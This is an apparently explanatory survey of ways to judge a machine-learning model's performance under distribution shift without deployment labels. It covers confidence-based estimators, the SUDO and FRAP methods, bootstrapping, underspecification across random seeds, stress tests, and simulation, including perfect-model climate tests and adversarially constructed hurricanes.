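|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator was accurate only for the kind of change it assumes. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance had stayed the same would have been more accurate than using the estimators.

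Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each change separately on labelled source data. If age is missing from 60% of deployment records, they delete it from the same share of source records and fill the gaps the way the deployed software does. They weight the source cases to match the deployment population, using only inputs the fault did not affect. They then run the model on the altered cases and score its predictions against the known labels.

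The new method assumes that someone has identified the faults, and that cases with the same unaffected inputs have the same mix of other inputs and outcomes in both settings. Leest and colleagues tested it by adding faults to real datasets. When data were missing from the music service's records, the new method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data, assuming no change was more accurate, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 3.4 for the new method.

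The researchers also tracked the cancellation model over 12 weeks of data with several added faults. The method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8, when the actual cancellation rate was nearly double the previous week's. The fall also occurred without the added faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause. A change in how likely similar users were to cancel would explain the fall, and neither step of the method can reproduce such a change.

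### Temporary labels

The methods so far give an overall score, but a hospital may mainly want to know which predictions a doctor should review. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024) designed a method called SUDO for this in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*. SUDO sorts deployment cases into groups by the model's score and tests which label suits each group better.

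To calculate the SUDO value for skin lesions that a model gives a 70% to 80% chance of being malignant, the assessor temporarily labels a sample of them "malignant", adds an equal number of source lesions known to be benign, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. The assessor measures the classifier's AUROC on held-out source lesions with known labels, then repeats the process with the same sample labelled "benign" and source lesions known to be malignant. The SUDO value is the difference between the two scores. If nearly all the lesions in the group are malignant, the first classifier should do much better than the second. If the group is an even mixture, the two should do about equally well, so the assessor treats the group's predictions as unreliable when the value is near zero.

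This depends on both malignant and benign lesions in deployment looking enough like their counterparts in the source. Otherwise, a classifier trained on correct temporary labels could still do badly on the source lesions.

Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on 656 skin images from patients with a range of skin tones. The AUROC of two existing models fell from 0.88 and 0.92 on their own data to 0.56 and 0.67 on these images. Across ten score groups, the absolute correlation between the SUDO value and the true share of malignant lesions was 0.84 for one model and 0.76 for the other. It was 0.79 for a model that detects tumours in tissue images, tested on images from a hospital it was not trained on. These correlations show that SUDO can rank groups by their share of positive cases, but they don't provide a way to convert a SUDO value into an accuracy.

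The preprint *SUDO* also applies its method to notes on cancer patients, to classify how well each patient could manage daily activities. Many notes had no label, so it uses survival as a substitute. It reports a median survival of 1.87 years for the 12,603 patients whom the method placed in the healthier group and 0.68 years for the 552 in the sicker group. Among patients with known labels, the medians were 2.07 and 0.95 years. This is good evidence that the groups are in the right order, but weaker evidence about individual labels, since survival also depends on many other things.

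In simulations, SUDO still worked when the classes were heavily imbalanced and when there was a third class that was absent from the source. It became less useful when the researchers greatly changed how the cases in each class were distributed. They leave open which other kinds of shift would make it fail. Its correlation with the true share of positives dropped from 0.99 to 0.33 when they randomly flipped half of the held-out yes-or-no labels, which is an extreme test because it leaves no information in those labels.

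### Help from a second model

A model's own confidence is least useful when the model is confidently wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second, more broadly trained model to help judge a specialised image classifier. This second model is CLIP or SigLIP, both of which were trained on large collections of images paired with text.

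Their method, FRAP, rescales the second model's probabilities to be about as confident as the specialised model's. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how well the specialised model's probabilities agree with that average. Suppose the specialised model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. If the second model gives "cat" 80%, the agreement score is 0.78. If it gives "dog" 80%, the score is 0.56, although the specialised model is equally confident in both cases. FRAP then sets a threshold on the source data, as ATC does, and counts deployment images scoring below it as errors.

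FRAP assumes covariate shift and the same classes in both settings. It also needs the second model to be right reasonably often when the specialised model is wrong. If both models confidently classify the same dog as a cat, the agreement score is high and FRAP counts the answer as correct.

Across 18 groups of tests, FRAP with CLIP had an average estimation error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method, about 8.5 for ATC and 12.3 for average confidence. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.32, so combining the two models helped. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities, FRAP's error rose to 8.10, still slightly below ATC's. CLIP's predictions therefore seem to account for most of FRAP's advantage over ATC.

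Changing the details of FRAP could change its error by more than its lead over the best earlier method. With SigLIP as the second model, the average error was 7.32 points when FRAP adjusted the rescaling to the deployment images and 5.65 with a fixed setting. With CLIP, the fixed setting did slightly worse, at 6.61. An assessor without labels could not have known which combination would do best.

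### Who checks the estimators

The same difficulty arises when choosing between methods. Researchers rank estimators on benchmarks where they know the labels, and those rankings may not hold for another shift or even another model. ATC and average confidence changed places between two papers that used datasets with the same names:

| Estimation error in points | Average confidence, Garg and colleagues | ATC, Garg and colleagues | Average confidence, Li and colleagues | ATC, Li and colleagues |
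|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), natural shifts | 6.9 | 2.9 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 1.5 |

On the digits, ATC did better than average confidence in Garg and colleagues' tests but worse in Li and colleagues'. The papers used different networks for that test, and Li and colleagues also included models from different stages of training. Either difference might explain the reversal, but an assessor with a new model would not know which paper's results apply to it.

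Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, also found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases under simulated covariate shifts. However, the relative quality of the methods was "heavily case-dependent".

Tuning an estimator on labelled examples of shift doesn't remove the problem. On a benchmark of living things, Garg and colleagues fitted a line relating difference of confidence to true accuracy on shifts involving familiar subpopulations, then applied it to unseen subpopulations. The fitted line reduced the estimation error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without such fitting. The relationship between confidence and accuracy was different for the new kind of shift. Trusting any estimator on a new shift therefore means extrapolating from the shifts on which it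 was tested.

An assessor can at least test the estimator on the source hospitals by holding out each one in turn, as described earlier, estimating the model's accuracy there without using the labels, and comparing the estimate with the true accuracy. Five source hospitals give five estimation errors. The assessor should also calculate the errors that result from assuming accuracy doesn't change, because an estimator that can't beat that assumption isn't worth using.

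Suppose the five errors are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 11 points. The average is 4, but the 11 deserves more attention. If the new hospital is like a random draw from the same group as the other five, its error has a 1 in 6 chance of being the largest, and so above 11 points. This doesn't hold if the new hospital differs from the five in a way that they don't differ from one another.

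## Perturbing inputs and refitting the model

The methods in the previous section estimate the accuracy of one fitted model. An assessor can also change how the model is fitted or the cases it receives, and see how much the predictions shift. There are three common ways to do this.

| Procedure | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Which cases happened to be in the training data | The kind of model, and the population the cases came from |
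| Refitting with new seeds or settings | Which of many equally good models the training finds | The training data |
| Perturbing inputs | The cases the model receives | The fitted model |

### Resampling the cases

A team that had collected a different 500 patients from the same hospitals would have fitted a somewhat different model. The bootstrap imitates this using only the patients the team already has. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, recommend these steps for a medical model fitted to *n* patients:

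1. Draw *n* patients at random from the training data, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Repeat the whole fitting process on this sample, including any tuning or selection of variables.
3. Use the new model to predict for every original patient.
4. Do this at least 200 times and record the spread of predictions for each patient.

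One test of this method used data from 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 7% of whom died within 30 days. For a patient whose predicted risk of death was 20%, the refitted models gave risks from 15% to 25%. When the whole process was repeated with only 500 of the patients, chosen at random, the range for a patient with the same predicted risk was from about 0% to 80%.

The usual scores did not reveal this instability. The model fitted to 500 patients had an AUROC of 0.82, slightly above the 0.80 of the model fitted to everyone, and 95% of its bootstrap versions scored between 0.77 and 0.82. AUROC summarizes performance across all patients, so it can stay steady while the predictions for particular patients vary widely. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, some patients with a predicted risk of 20% would have a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold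 in another version of the model.

A prediction with a narrow spread is precise but can still be wrong. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, stresses that bootstrap results centre on the estimate from the original data, not on the true value, however many samples one draws. He also notes that the bootstrap fails altogether for the maximum of a variable. For example, resampling storm records can't produce a storm stronger than the strongest one on record.

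### When every refit has the same flaw

The bootstrap also can't reveal that the team chose the wrong kind of model. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = *x* + 0.4*x*(1 − *x*), but the team assumes a straight line. Between 0 and 1, the true curve is never more than 0.1 away from the line *y* = *x*. At *x* = 3, the true value is 0.6 and the line gives 3, a difference of 2.4.

Suppose the team has 100 cases spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the labels contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best straight line is about *y* = *x* + 0.07. Its typical error on held-out cases is 0.202, compared with 0.200 for the true curve, so a held-out test of ordinary size would not tell them apart. When the team bootstraps the line, the 95% interval at *x* = 3 typically runs from about 2.7 to 3.4, far above the true value of 0.6. With 10,000 cases, the interval narrows to about 3.03 to 3.10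 but is still far too high.

If the team had allowed a squared term, the interval from 100 cases would typically run from about −2.7 to 3.9. That is too wide to be useful, but it includes the true value. The first interval was narrow only because the team assumed a straight line.

Bayesian fitting, which gives a range of plausible parameter values instead of one, has the same weakness. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) explains why for models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. As the amount of data grows, a Bayesian fit narrows to the single set of parameters with the lowest average error, so the stated uncertainty shrinks to zero even if no set of parameters fits every case.

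Their remedy is to find, for each training case, the parameters that fit that case exactly and the other cases as well as possible. The spread of these parameters indicates how badly the form of the model fits. For tungsten, the resulting ranges contained the directly calculated value of every material property they tested, but they had deliberately chosen training data that covered a broad range of atomic arrangements. In the straight-line example, the method would give a range even without noise, but it would extend only about 0.3 on either side of the prediction at *x* = 3, because the method measures the misfit between 0 and 1, where the misfit is small.

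The undercoverage can be large. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) describes fitting many versions of a blood-clotting model with a structural error. The versions tracked the training data closely because their parameters compensated for much of the error, but their 95% intervals contained the true curve at only 31% to 48% of time points.

### Many models with the same score

Choosing the right kind of model doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. Those models may behave differently in deployment, and their held-out scores can't be used to tell which ones will work there.

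The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person initially passes the disease to β others a day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. With either β = 0.2 and *D* = 10 or β = 0.6 and *D* = 2, infections grow by about 10% a day, but they peak at 15% of the population in the first case and 1.5% in the second. The researchers generated their data from the same equations they fitted, so the form of the model was correct. Even so, the starting value they gave the fitting algorithm determined the forecast.

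Neural networks have far more parameters, and training one usually involves random choices, such as its initial values and the order of the training cases. A number called the seed fixes those choices. D'Amour and colleagues used it to test for underspecification:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only the seed or some other detail that should not matter.
2. Confirm that the held-out scores are nearly the same.
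3. Run every version on a stress test, which checks behaviour that the held-out test does not.
4. Compare how much the versions vary on the stress test with how much they vary on the held-out test, and check whether a better held-out score goes with a better stress-test score.

A stress test can be stratified, shifted or contrastive. A stratified test scores the model separately for each subgroup, such as patients with each skin type. A shifted test scores it on altered or newly collected data. A contrastive test changes one case at a time and checks whether the prediction responds as it should.

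### What happened under stress

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all starting from the same partly trained version. The shifted tests used ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage and ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in varied positions and surroundings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

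| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The researchers found no clear relationship between a copy's held-out accuracy and its accuracy on damaged images, so picking the copy with the best held-out score wouldn't have helped. But the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the copies' average accuracy by 56 points, and most of that loss was common to all 50.

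The second experiment used records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three kinds, to predict sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. But a network can learn hospital habits instead of signs of kidney trouble, because staff usually order a routine set of tests in the morning and extra ones for patients they are watching closely. The researchers therefore shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

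Performance got worse and varied more. One network was far more sensitive to the changes than another that differed only in its random seed. Most of the decisions that flipped in one network involved different patients or times from those that flipped in the other. A version trained without the time of day did equally well on held-out data, and a hospital with different routines would have good reason to prefer it.

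Underspecification also affects newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six different random seeds. The share of words the six versions got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks. It varied by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, where the version that had done best on the audiobooks did worst.

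The same experiment shows why bootstrapping the test data can't replace refitting. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. When the researchers bootstrapped the test recordings for a single version, the 95% interval was 1.76 points wide. An assessor who trained only one version and reported that interval would have left out the larger source of uncertainty. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

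### Perturbations with a known right response

Held-out cases already have labels, so an assessor can alter them and still know how the model should respond. Some changes should not affect the prediction. D'Amour and colleagues made one such change when they tested BERT, a language model they had trained to rate how similar two sentences are. The model should rate "a doctor is walking" as equally similar to "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". They compared these ratings for many professions across 100 versions of the model trained with different random seeds.

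All the versions were about equally good at the original task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. But they differed widely in how closely the gap between the "woman" and "man" ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. Evidently, a model could learn the task well without relying heavily on gender.

Other changes should move the prediction in a known direction. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asked five clinicians how an increase in each of a model's inputs should affect a prostate cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years. They settled on nine inputs, including age and tumour stage, for which an increase should only lower that chance. They then varied one input at a time, setting it to each possible value for every test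 patient and averaging the predictions at each value.

The model was trained on 68,345 patients and had an AUROC of 0.77, but its predicted survival rose and fell erratically as the cancer became more advanced, even at values common in the training data. The researchers fitted another version in which predicted survival could not rise when any of the nine inputs increased. Its AUROC was also 0.77, so the implausible version had no advantage on held-out data. Constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge did reduce performance.

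This is good evidence that clinicians can spot faults that a held-out test misses. But it doesn't show that the constrained model works better elsewhere, because Vallon and colleagues tested both versions on patients from the same database. Some of the odd curves may also come from unrealistic cases. The model has separate inputs for the stage of the original tumour and the overall stage of the cancer, and changing one but not the other can create patients who could not exist.

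How a model should respond to a changed input depends on what the change represents. Adding 5 points to every blood pressure reading given to a maternal-risk model could represent a real rise in blood pressure, in which case the predicted risk should not fall. It could also represent a cuff at the new clinic that reads too high, in which case the women's labels stay the same. If the model then flags 35% of the women who are not at high risk, up from 20% before the change, the faulty cuff would cause 15 extra false alarms per 100 such women.

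Evaluators should write down the right response before running the test, so that nobody can explain away a bad result afterwards. They should base the size of the change on measured differences between the two settings, such as those between the old and new devices. An expert should also look at a sample of the altered cases. If pixelation makes a photograph unrecognisable to everyone, a wrong answer is not much evidence against the model.

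### Forcing models apart

Retraining with new seeds finds only some of the models that fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments therefore underestimate the problem. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched more actively, training several models at once to do well on the source data while relying on different features.

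For each training image, they calculated how much each model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This list of numbers is called the input gradient. They then penalized every pair of models by

cos²(angle between their input gradients),

which is 1 if the two models respond to the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if the gradients are at right angles. A second penalty stopped the models from meeting this condition by responding to isolated pixels, which seldom vary on their own in real images.

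The method was tested on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one of the four pictures was enough to determine the label. In each of four test sets, only one picture still matched the label and the others were random. Models trained in the ordinary way were right 99.8% of the time when the handwritten digit still matched, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it did not. Refitting such a model with new seeds would have made it look very stable, because every version relied on the digit.

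With both penalties and some further training, one model in a group of eight scored 91% when only the house number matched, one scored 81% for clothing and one scored 67% for vehicles. Models trained directly on data from those settings reached 92%, 81% and 69%. The original training data contained the necessary information, but models trained in the ordinary way did not use it.

Teney and colleagues studied tissue images from several hospitals, with tumours visible in some of the images. They kept most of a trained network fixed and refitted only its last step. Accuracy at a new hospital was 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across six seeds. When they trained 12 versions of the last step and forced them to differ from each other, some versions were more accurate than before and others less, and the best averaged 81.6%. Earlier researchers had retrained the whole network with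 different seeds, and its accuracy at new hospitals varied widely. Refitting only part of a model can therefore make its accuracy seem more stable than it is.

If a bad model can get a good held-out score, the source data can't rule out that the deployed model is bad too, though this doesn't prove that it is. Teney and colleagues also needed labels from the new hospital to identify the best of their versions, although they estimate that fewer than 1,000 labelled images would have been enough.

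### How much weight to give the results

Disagreement between refitted models is direct evidence of error, and measuring it takes no labels. If two models give different answers for a case that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two models that disagree on 50% of deployment cases must therefore have an average error rate of at least 25%, under any kind of shift.

Agreement between models does not put an upper limit on their error rate. In D'Amour and colleagues' results for ObjectNet, disagreement alone could not reveal most of the errors. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 50.9% of the images, which implies an average error rate of at least 25%, but the actual rate was 74%. For BiT, the copies disagreed on 25.3%, which implies an error rate of at least 13%, and the actual rate was 48%.

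Refitted models share their training data, so they share its gaps and mislabelled cases. If the source hospitals never treated a certain group of patients, changing the seed or resampling the data will not add them. Models that other teams have built from different data are less likely to have the same gaps. Averaging the refitted versions makes predictions steadier but does not remove any error they share. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that the average may do worse under stress than one carefully chosen version, because some versions perform badly in new settings.

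The results are still useful for individual decisions. Suppose a clinic refers every woman whose risk is above 5%, and 20 refitted models give one woman risk estimates ranging from 2% to 30%. The clinic should have her examined, even if the average estimate is below 5%. If all 20 models estimate another woman's risk at 2%, their agreement is a reason to send her home only if the training data included enough women like her and the readings that indicated low risk in those data mean the same at this clinic.

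## Testing on simulated data

A simulation is a program that generates cases from assumptions about how inputs and labels arise. Unlike refitting a model, it can add patients whom the source hospitals never treated. It produces a label with each input, so an assessor can score a model in a setting nobody has observed, but the score applies to the real setting only if the assumptions hold there.

### From a mechanism to an error rate

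1. Write down a mechanism, which is an account of what causes the inputs and the labels.
2. Fit its unknown quantities to the source data, and check that it reproduces those data, including the model's measured error.
3. Change whatever deployment will change, and leave the rest alone.
4. Generate many cases with their labels.
5. Run the model on the inputs and score its predictions.
6. Repeat with rival mechanisms that fit the source data equally well.

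Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a disease whenever the patient's blood has a high level of a certain protein. At the source hospital, 25% of patients have the disease, and all of them take a drug for it. The protein level is high in 80% of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones, so the model is wrong about 5% of patients. A clinic wants to use the model to screen patients before any of them have started treatment, and it also expects 25% of its patients to have the disease.

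Under mechanism A, the disease raises the protein level. Removing the drug doesn't change that level, so the model still misses a fifth of the sick patients and its error rate is 5%. Under mechanism B, the drug raises the protein level. Nobody at the clinic takes it, so the model misses every sick patient and its error rate is 25%. Both mechanisms fit the source data perfectly, because every sick patient there took the drug and no healthy patient did.

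This exercise gives an error range of 5% to 25%. Reporting the midpoint, 15%, would treat the mechanisms as equally likely, which nothing in the source data supports. Generating a million cases instead of a thousand would make each figure more precise but would not narrow the range. If the clinic tolerates up to 10% error, it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a trial that gave the drug to healthy volunteers and measured their protein levels.

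The true error rate could also lie outside the range, because the range covers only the mechanisms the assessor tried. If the disease raises the protein level and the drug partly suppresses it, the model would catch more of the untreated patients and its error rate would be below 5%.

### Generating test cases from the source data

Writing a mechanism by hand is difficult when each case has dozens of variables. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, use a generative model instead, a program that learns to produce artificial cases resembling real ones. They train it on the labelled test set so that it can complete a case once some of the variables are fixed. To imitate a clinic with older patients, they draw ages from the clinic's age distribution, let the generator fill in everything else, including the label, and score the predictive model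 on the results. The artificial cases follow the distribution

*Q*(chosen variables) × *P*(all other variables | chosen variables).

The first factor comes from what the assessor knows or supposes about deployment, and the second comes from the source data. The shift is called label shift if the chosen variable is the label, and covariate shift if the chosen variables are all the inputs. The method does not cover concept shift.

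Van Breugel and colleagues first used artificial test cases for small groups, where ordinary test sets are least informative. In one census dataset, the smallest combination of race and age had only two test cases. For groups defined by two variables, accuracy estimates from artificial cases were off by 11.9 points on average, which is still large but smaller than the 20.3 points for estimates from the real test cases alone. The artificial cases contain no new information, but they reduce noise because the generator applies patterns from the whole dataset to the small group. They would mislead an assessor if the group followed different patterns.

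In a second experiment, they shifted the average of one variable at a time in five datasets. Accuracy estimates from simulated data were off by an average of 2.0 to 5.6 points, depending on the dataset. Estimates from resampling the real cases to match the shift were off by 15.9 to 25.1 points, because few real cases had the values that became common after the shift.

The most demanding test used models trained on American cancer patients and applied to British ones. The generator received only a few facts about the British patients, such as the distributions of age and tumour stage.

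| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Artificial cases | 2.3 |
| Resampled American cases | 18.0 |
| Difference of confidence | 20.1 |
| Importance weighting | 21.5 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 24.9 |
| American test score, unadjusted | 25.8 |

The methods in the third to fifth rows did badly even though they had complete unlabelled British records. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest this is because they rely on a model's probabilities, which may work less well for the kinds of model commonly used on tabular data. The result is impressive, but it comes from one pair of countries and depended on patients with the same values of the chosen variables being alike in both places. Nobody could have confirmed that without British labels.

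One way to measure an estimate's uncertainty is to train several generators from different random starting points and report the average estimate plus or minus two standard deviations. In tests with five or ten generators, these intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals and contained the true accuracy more often. But the generators all learn from the same test set, so their estimates can be close together and still wrong, as can happen with refitted models.

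### Learning from simulated drift

Simulation can also show how far to trust an accuracy estimate made without labels. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, created artificial shifts, usually called drift, in 15 public datasets. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Divide a labelled dataset in two by one variable, for example into younger and older people.
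2. Mix the halves in one proportion to make the source data and in the opposite proportion to make the deployment data. A 50:50 mix gives no drift, and a 100:0 mix gives two settings with no age group in common.
3. Fit a model to the source data, estimate its accuracy on the deployment data without using the labels, then use the labels to measure the estimation error.
4. Repeat this with other variables, proportions and datasets, and train a second model to predict the size of the estimation error from signs that are visible without labels.

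The most useful of those signs came from classifiers trained to tell source inputs from deployment inputs. Elder and colleagues trained the second model on 14 datasets and tested it on the fifteenth, leaving out each in turn. They penalized its intervals for being too narrow to include the true accuracy or wider than necessary.

For one accuracy estimator, intervals based on the ordinary standard error had an average loss of 2.41. Multiplying those intervals by a single constant, chosen using the simulated drift, reduced the loss to 1.77, and the second model reduced it to 1.33. The researchers then tested the second model on a different kind of drift, made by removing 50% to 70% of the cases most or least similar to a randomly chosen one. The average loss there was 1.75 for the ordinary intervals, 1.15 with the constant and 0.97 with the second model. The constant alone provided more than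 half of the improvement in both tests, so a team could get much of the benefit without building the second model.

Both kinds of drift only change which real cases appear in which setting. Every case keeps its label, so the intervals do not reflect concept shift and could be far too narrow at a hospital that defines the disease differently. An assessor with data from several hospitals should also test the estimator by holding out each hospital in turn, as described earlier.

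### One climate model as the real world

Climate scientists need predictions for the 2090s but can't wait for measurements to test them. They can instead treat one climate simulation as if it were the real world, fit a method to the simulation's past and score the method on the simulation's future. This is called a perfect-model test, where "perfect" means that the simulation is treated as the truth, not that it is accurate.

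Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues tested downscaling this way in *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate* (2018). Downscaling turns the coarse output of a global climate model into local predictions. The researchers used a simulation with a 25 km grid as the "observations" and averaged it over areas about 200 km across to imitate a coarser climate model. They fitted a downscaling method to the years 1979 to 2008 and scored it on 2086 to 2095, under strong warming.

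The method, quantile mapping, matches temperatures by rank, so a coarse temperature higher than those on 90% of past days becomes the local temperature that was higher than those on 90% of past days. One version uses the temperatures themselves. The other subtracts each period's average for the time of year and adds it back at the end. The table gives skill scores for daily maximum temperature at two places, and higher scores are better.

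| Place and period | Plain temperatures | Averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| South Florida, July, past | 42.8 | 39.9 |
| South Florida, July, future | 5.1 | 42.1 |
| Colorado mountains, May, past | 29.0 | 21.8 |
| Colorado mountains, May, future | 71.2 | 24.7 |

In Florida, the two versions did about equally well on past data, but the plain version did very poorly on future data. Most future July days were hotter than any July day in the fitting period, so there was no past rank to match them to. The plain version applied the correction for the hottest past day to all of them, which made its predictions much too hot. Subtracting the averages brought the future days within the range of past ones.

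In Colorado, subtracting the averages made the results worse. Snow had kept the local temperature well below the coarse one on many past May days, but the simulated future had no snow there in May. With the averages subtracted, the warm future days looked like the snowy past ones, so the method corrected for absent snow. Lanzante and colleagues conclude that these failures would be difficult, if not impossible, to find from historical data alone.

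Recent machine-learning methods have a related weakness. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) compared how 40 versions of downscaling models from 13 institutions performed over the European Alps, Southern Africa and New Zealand. Participants fitted their models to a detailed regional simulation of 1961 to 1980 and predicted 2041 to 2060. The organisers withheld the simulation's results for the test periods, so nobody could tune a model to them.

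In the simulation, the hottest day of the year warmed by 2.27°C in the Alps, 2.74°C in Southern Africa and 2.26°C in New Zealand. Most of the models predicted only 1.5°C to 2.0°C. They did worse on the wettest day of the year, whose rainfall increased by 7.5%, 18.2% and 18.5% in the three regions. Most models predicted increases of 2% to 8%, and one predicted a decrease in both Southern Africa and New Zealand.

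When the participants added the years 2080 to 2099 to the training data, most models came within 0.1°C to 0.3°C of the simulated warming. Predicting 2041 to 2060 then meant interpolating between two known periods, and the models also had twice as much training data. Most models still underestimated the change in extreme rainfall.

Among the models trained only on the past, those that scored well for temperature on held-out past years did not reliably score well in the future. Some models moved from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, and others did the reverse. A team choosing a temperature model by its historical score could therefore have picked a poor one for future use. The rankings for rainfall were much more stable.

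A model can also pass a perfect-model test by luck, especially if the simulated future differs only slightly from the past. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) therefore uses three climate models that differ in how strongly they warm, and it bars entrants from training on those models' output for the test period. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) explains that such a rule matters because large climate networks are often trained on simulations before they are fitted to a particular task, and those simulations may already include the future patterns that the test is meant to hide.

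### Building a storm that has not happened

Extreme events are so rare that an ordinary simulation may run for a very long time without producing the one an assessor wants. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for them directly. They started from the weather of 22 September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was moving north over the Atlantic, and looked for small changes to that weather that would send the hurricane into the American coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

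They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with corrections learned from past weather. Its software can calculate how a slight change to any starting value would alter the forecast. Over 1,000 rounds, Hakim and Agrawal adjusted the starting temperatures, winds and pressures to reduce the sum of three terms:

- the squared gap between the forecast pressure near Sandy's landfall two days later and a very low target
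- a penalty for changing the starting weather
- a penalty for abrupt changes in the first hour, which prevents the search from exploiting short-lived noise.

In the altered forecast, Fiona turned sharply west and merged with a trough, a southward dip in the jet stream. Its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, fell to 919 hectopascals (hPa), compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy. The same search turned four other hurricanes into Sandy-like storms with pressures of 922 to 936. How far the pressure falls depends on the weight the researchers choose for the second term, the penalty. With five times the penalty, Fiona's pressure fell only to about 940.

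The evidence so far is mixed on whether the atmosphere could produce such a storm. Two versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids gave pressures of 927 and 929 from the same altered start, with the storm in nearly the same place. Each of the three versions learned its corrections separately, but they share a design and a source of training data. The trough reached −22°C about 5.5 km up. Weather balloons at two nearby stations have recorded minimums of −21°C and −20°C for that date and hour, and −23°C for two days earlier in the calendar, so the trough's temperature is at the edge of the range measured there.

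Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes of about the same average size to the starting temperatures, and none produced anything like the altered storm. Such a storm must therefore be rare, but the search gives no estimate of how rare.

The main weakness is the grid. In the version Hakim and Agrawal used for the search, its cells are roughly 300 km wide, too wide to represent a hurricane's core. The unaltered forecast put Fiona's pressure at 985 to 990 hPa for most of the two days, but it was actually 930 to 935. The most useful next step, which they leave for later work, would be to run the altered starting weather through a detailed physical model that does represent the core. Anyone testing an AI weather model on the storm would also need such a run, because an invented storm has no measurements and forecasts of it can only be scored against another model's simulation.

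### When the simulator is wrong too

The main objection to all these tests is that the simulator may share the model's false assumptions. Suppose the team in the earlier straight-line example also generates its test cases by extending its line and adding noise. The model's typical error at *x* = 3 will then appear to be about 0.2, although the real error there is about 2.5. Wadoux and colleagues' modelled biomass map had a milder form of this problem.

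One response is to check the simulator's predictions against facts that weren't used to build it. Mechanism B in the first example implies that people who take the drug for some other disease should also have high levels of the protein. If they don't, the assessor can reject both that mechanism and the 25% figure. Reproducing the source data is not enough, because both mechanisms did that perfectly.

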